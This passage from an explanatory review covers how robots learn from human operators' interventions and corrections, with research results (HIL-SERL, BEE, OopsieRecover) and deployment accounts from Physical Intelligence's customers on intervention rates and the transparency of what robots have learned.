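Needless takeovers also deprive the robot of practice. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well HIL-SERL learned, and that letting the robot explore within safe limits often worked better than frequent guidance. It advises operators to complete the first three to five attempts themselves. After that, it advises them to let the robot continue until time runs out, even if it goes badly off course, and to complete the task again only after five failures in a row. The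 paper acknowledges that operators cannot follow this strictly. Worried operators would find it especially hard not to intervene, and letting a robot go badly off course with hot coffee would be a bad idea.

Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a small bonus for actions the operator chose, so that it explores them without having to copy them. The bonus could cause the same problem that praise causes for a learner that looks ahead. If it also raised the value of earlier actions, the robot would learn to value the mistakes that bring the operator in. The researchers prevent this by estimating the value of later situations separately, without the bonus. On a simple grid, a learner without this safeguard got stuck.

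In a test with four people supervising a simulated arm, this method did better than HG-DAgger, while HIL-SERL and a method that penalises the moments before a takeover failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. HIL-SERL might still have learned with longer practice. On a real two-armed robot, the new method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never did. The operator was in control for 18% of the training steps with the new method, compared with 25% for the other.

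Inconsistent corrections may still be partly informative. *BEE* (2026) builds on the observation that a person's corrections are consistent in some directions of movement and vary in others. Its robot follows the corrections closely in the consistent directions and has more freedom in the rest. An operator might always hold a cup at the same height but approach the table from either side. This refinement is useful, although people can also be consistently wrong.

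A correction alone doesn't show the robot why the person took over. *OopsieRecover* (2026) has the person explain why in words, for example to keep a mug upright while placing it on a plate. A vision-language model combines this explanation with the scene and the correction to propose more general explanations that the robot can apply in other situations.

### Robots at work and the people around them

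Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold is going wrong. Including Weave's data in the model's initial training halved interventions per load. Ultra's robots pack customers' orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses these interventions to train the next version of the model.

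Experts may intervene less often because they trust the robot more and wait longer before stepping in, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so a drop in interventions doesn't always mean the robot has improved. Ultra also reports a higher success rate with the newer model, so real improvement is the more likely explanation there, but both companies measured their own robots.

Neither account describes what went wrong in the remaining cases. If a robot misread a correction, the error would appear in these figures only as another failure or intervention. XPENG documented a failure of this type, its hesitant robot, but in its own comparison of training methods. Companies have less reason to publish a similar failure at a customer's site.

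The two accounts describe what the remote staff do but mention no signal that would show a laundromat's customers or warehouse workers what the robot has learned or when it is unsure. They compare different models and different sets of training data, so they cannot show whether a robot that revealed more about its learning would need fewer interventions, as Habibian and colleagues' experiment with the chair might lead us to hope.

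With Recap, the model already writes out its next step before moving, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and a screen could show this to an operator. The screen could also show the value function's running estimate of the robot's progress, but the operator would need to know when to doubt it. XPENG found that its value function rated a partly erased whiteboard too highly until the company added videos of people doing the task, so a display based on the earlier version would have overstated the robot's progress.

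Even developers can find it hard to tell what a large model has learned. Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, made a reasonable attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, although the company had not collected demonstrations of that task. When the company searched the training data, it found only two of its own recordings of a robot handling an air fryer, along with some from a public collection. People who bought such a robot for their home would have no training data to search, so they could find out what the robot had learned only by trying it.

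The same robot responded well to coaching, which needs no remote control. When told only to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and then did only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several coached attempts, the company trained another part of the system to generate the steps itself. Coaching would suit a home user better than taking over a robot's arms, but the company provides videos of it rather than success rates, and the coaches were not ordinary home users.

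Physical Intelligence expects its models to be used in homes and hospitals. Patients, nurses and people at home will not have hundreds of hours of practice, and they may be busy or unable to reach the controls. In October 2026, the company began testing a service that lets outside developers train its models on their own data. Some of that data may come from people with much less experience than the company's operators. Even the operators' corrections were too inconsistent for Recap's assumption to hold exactly.
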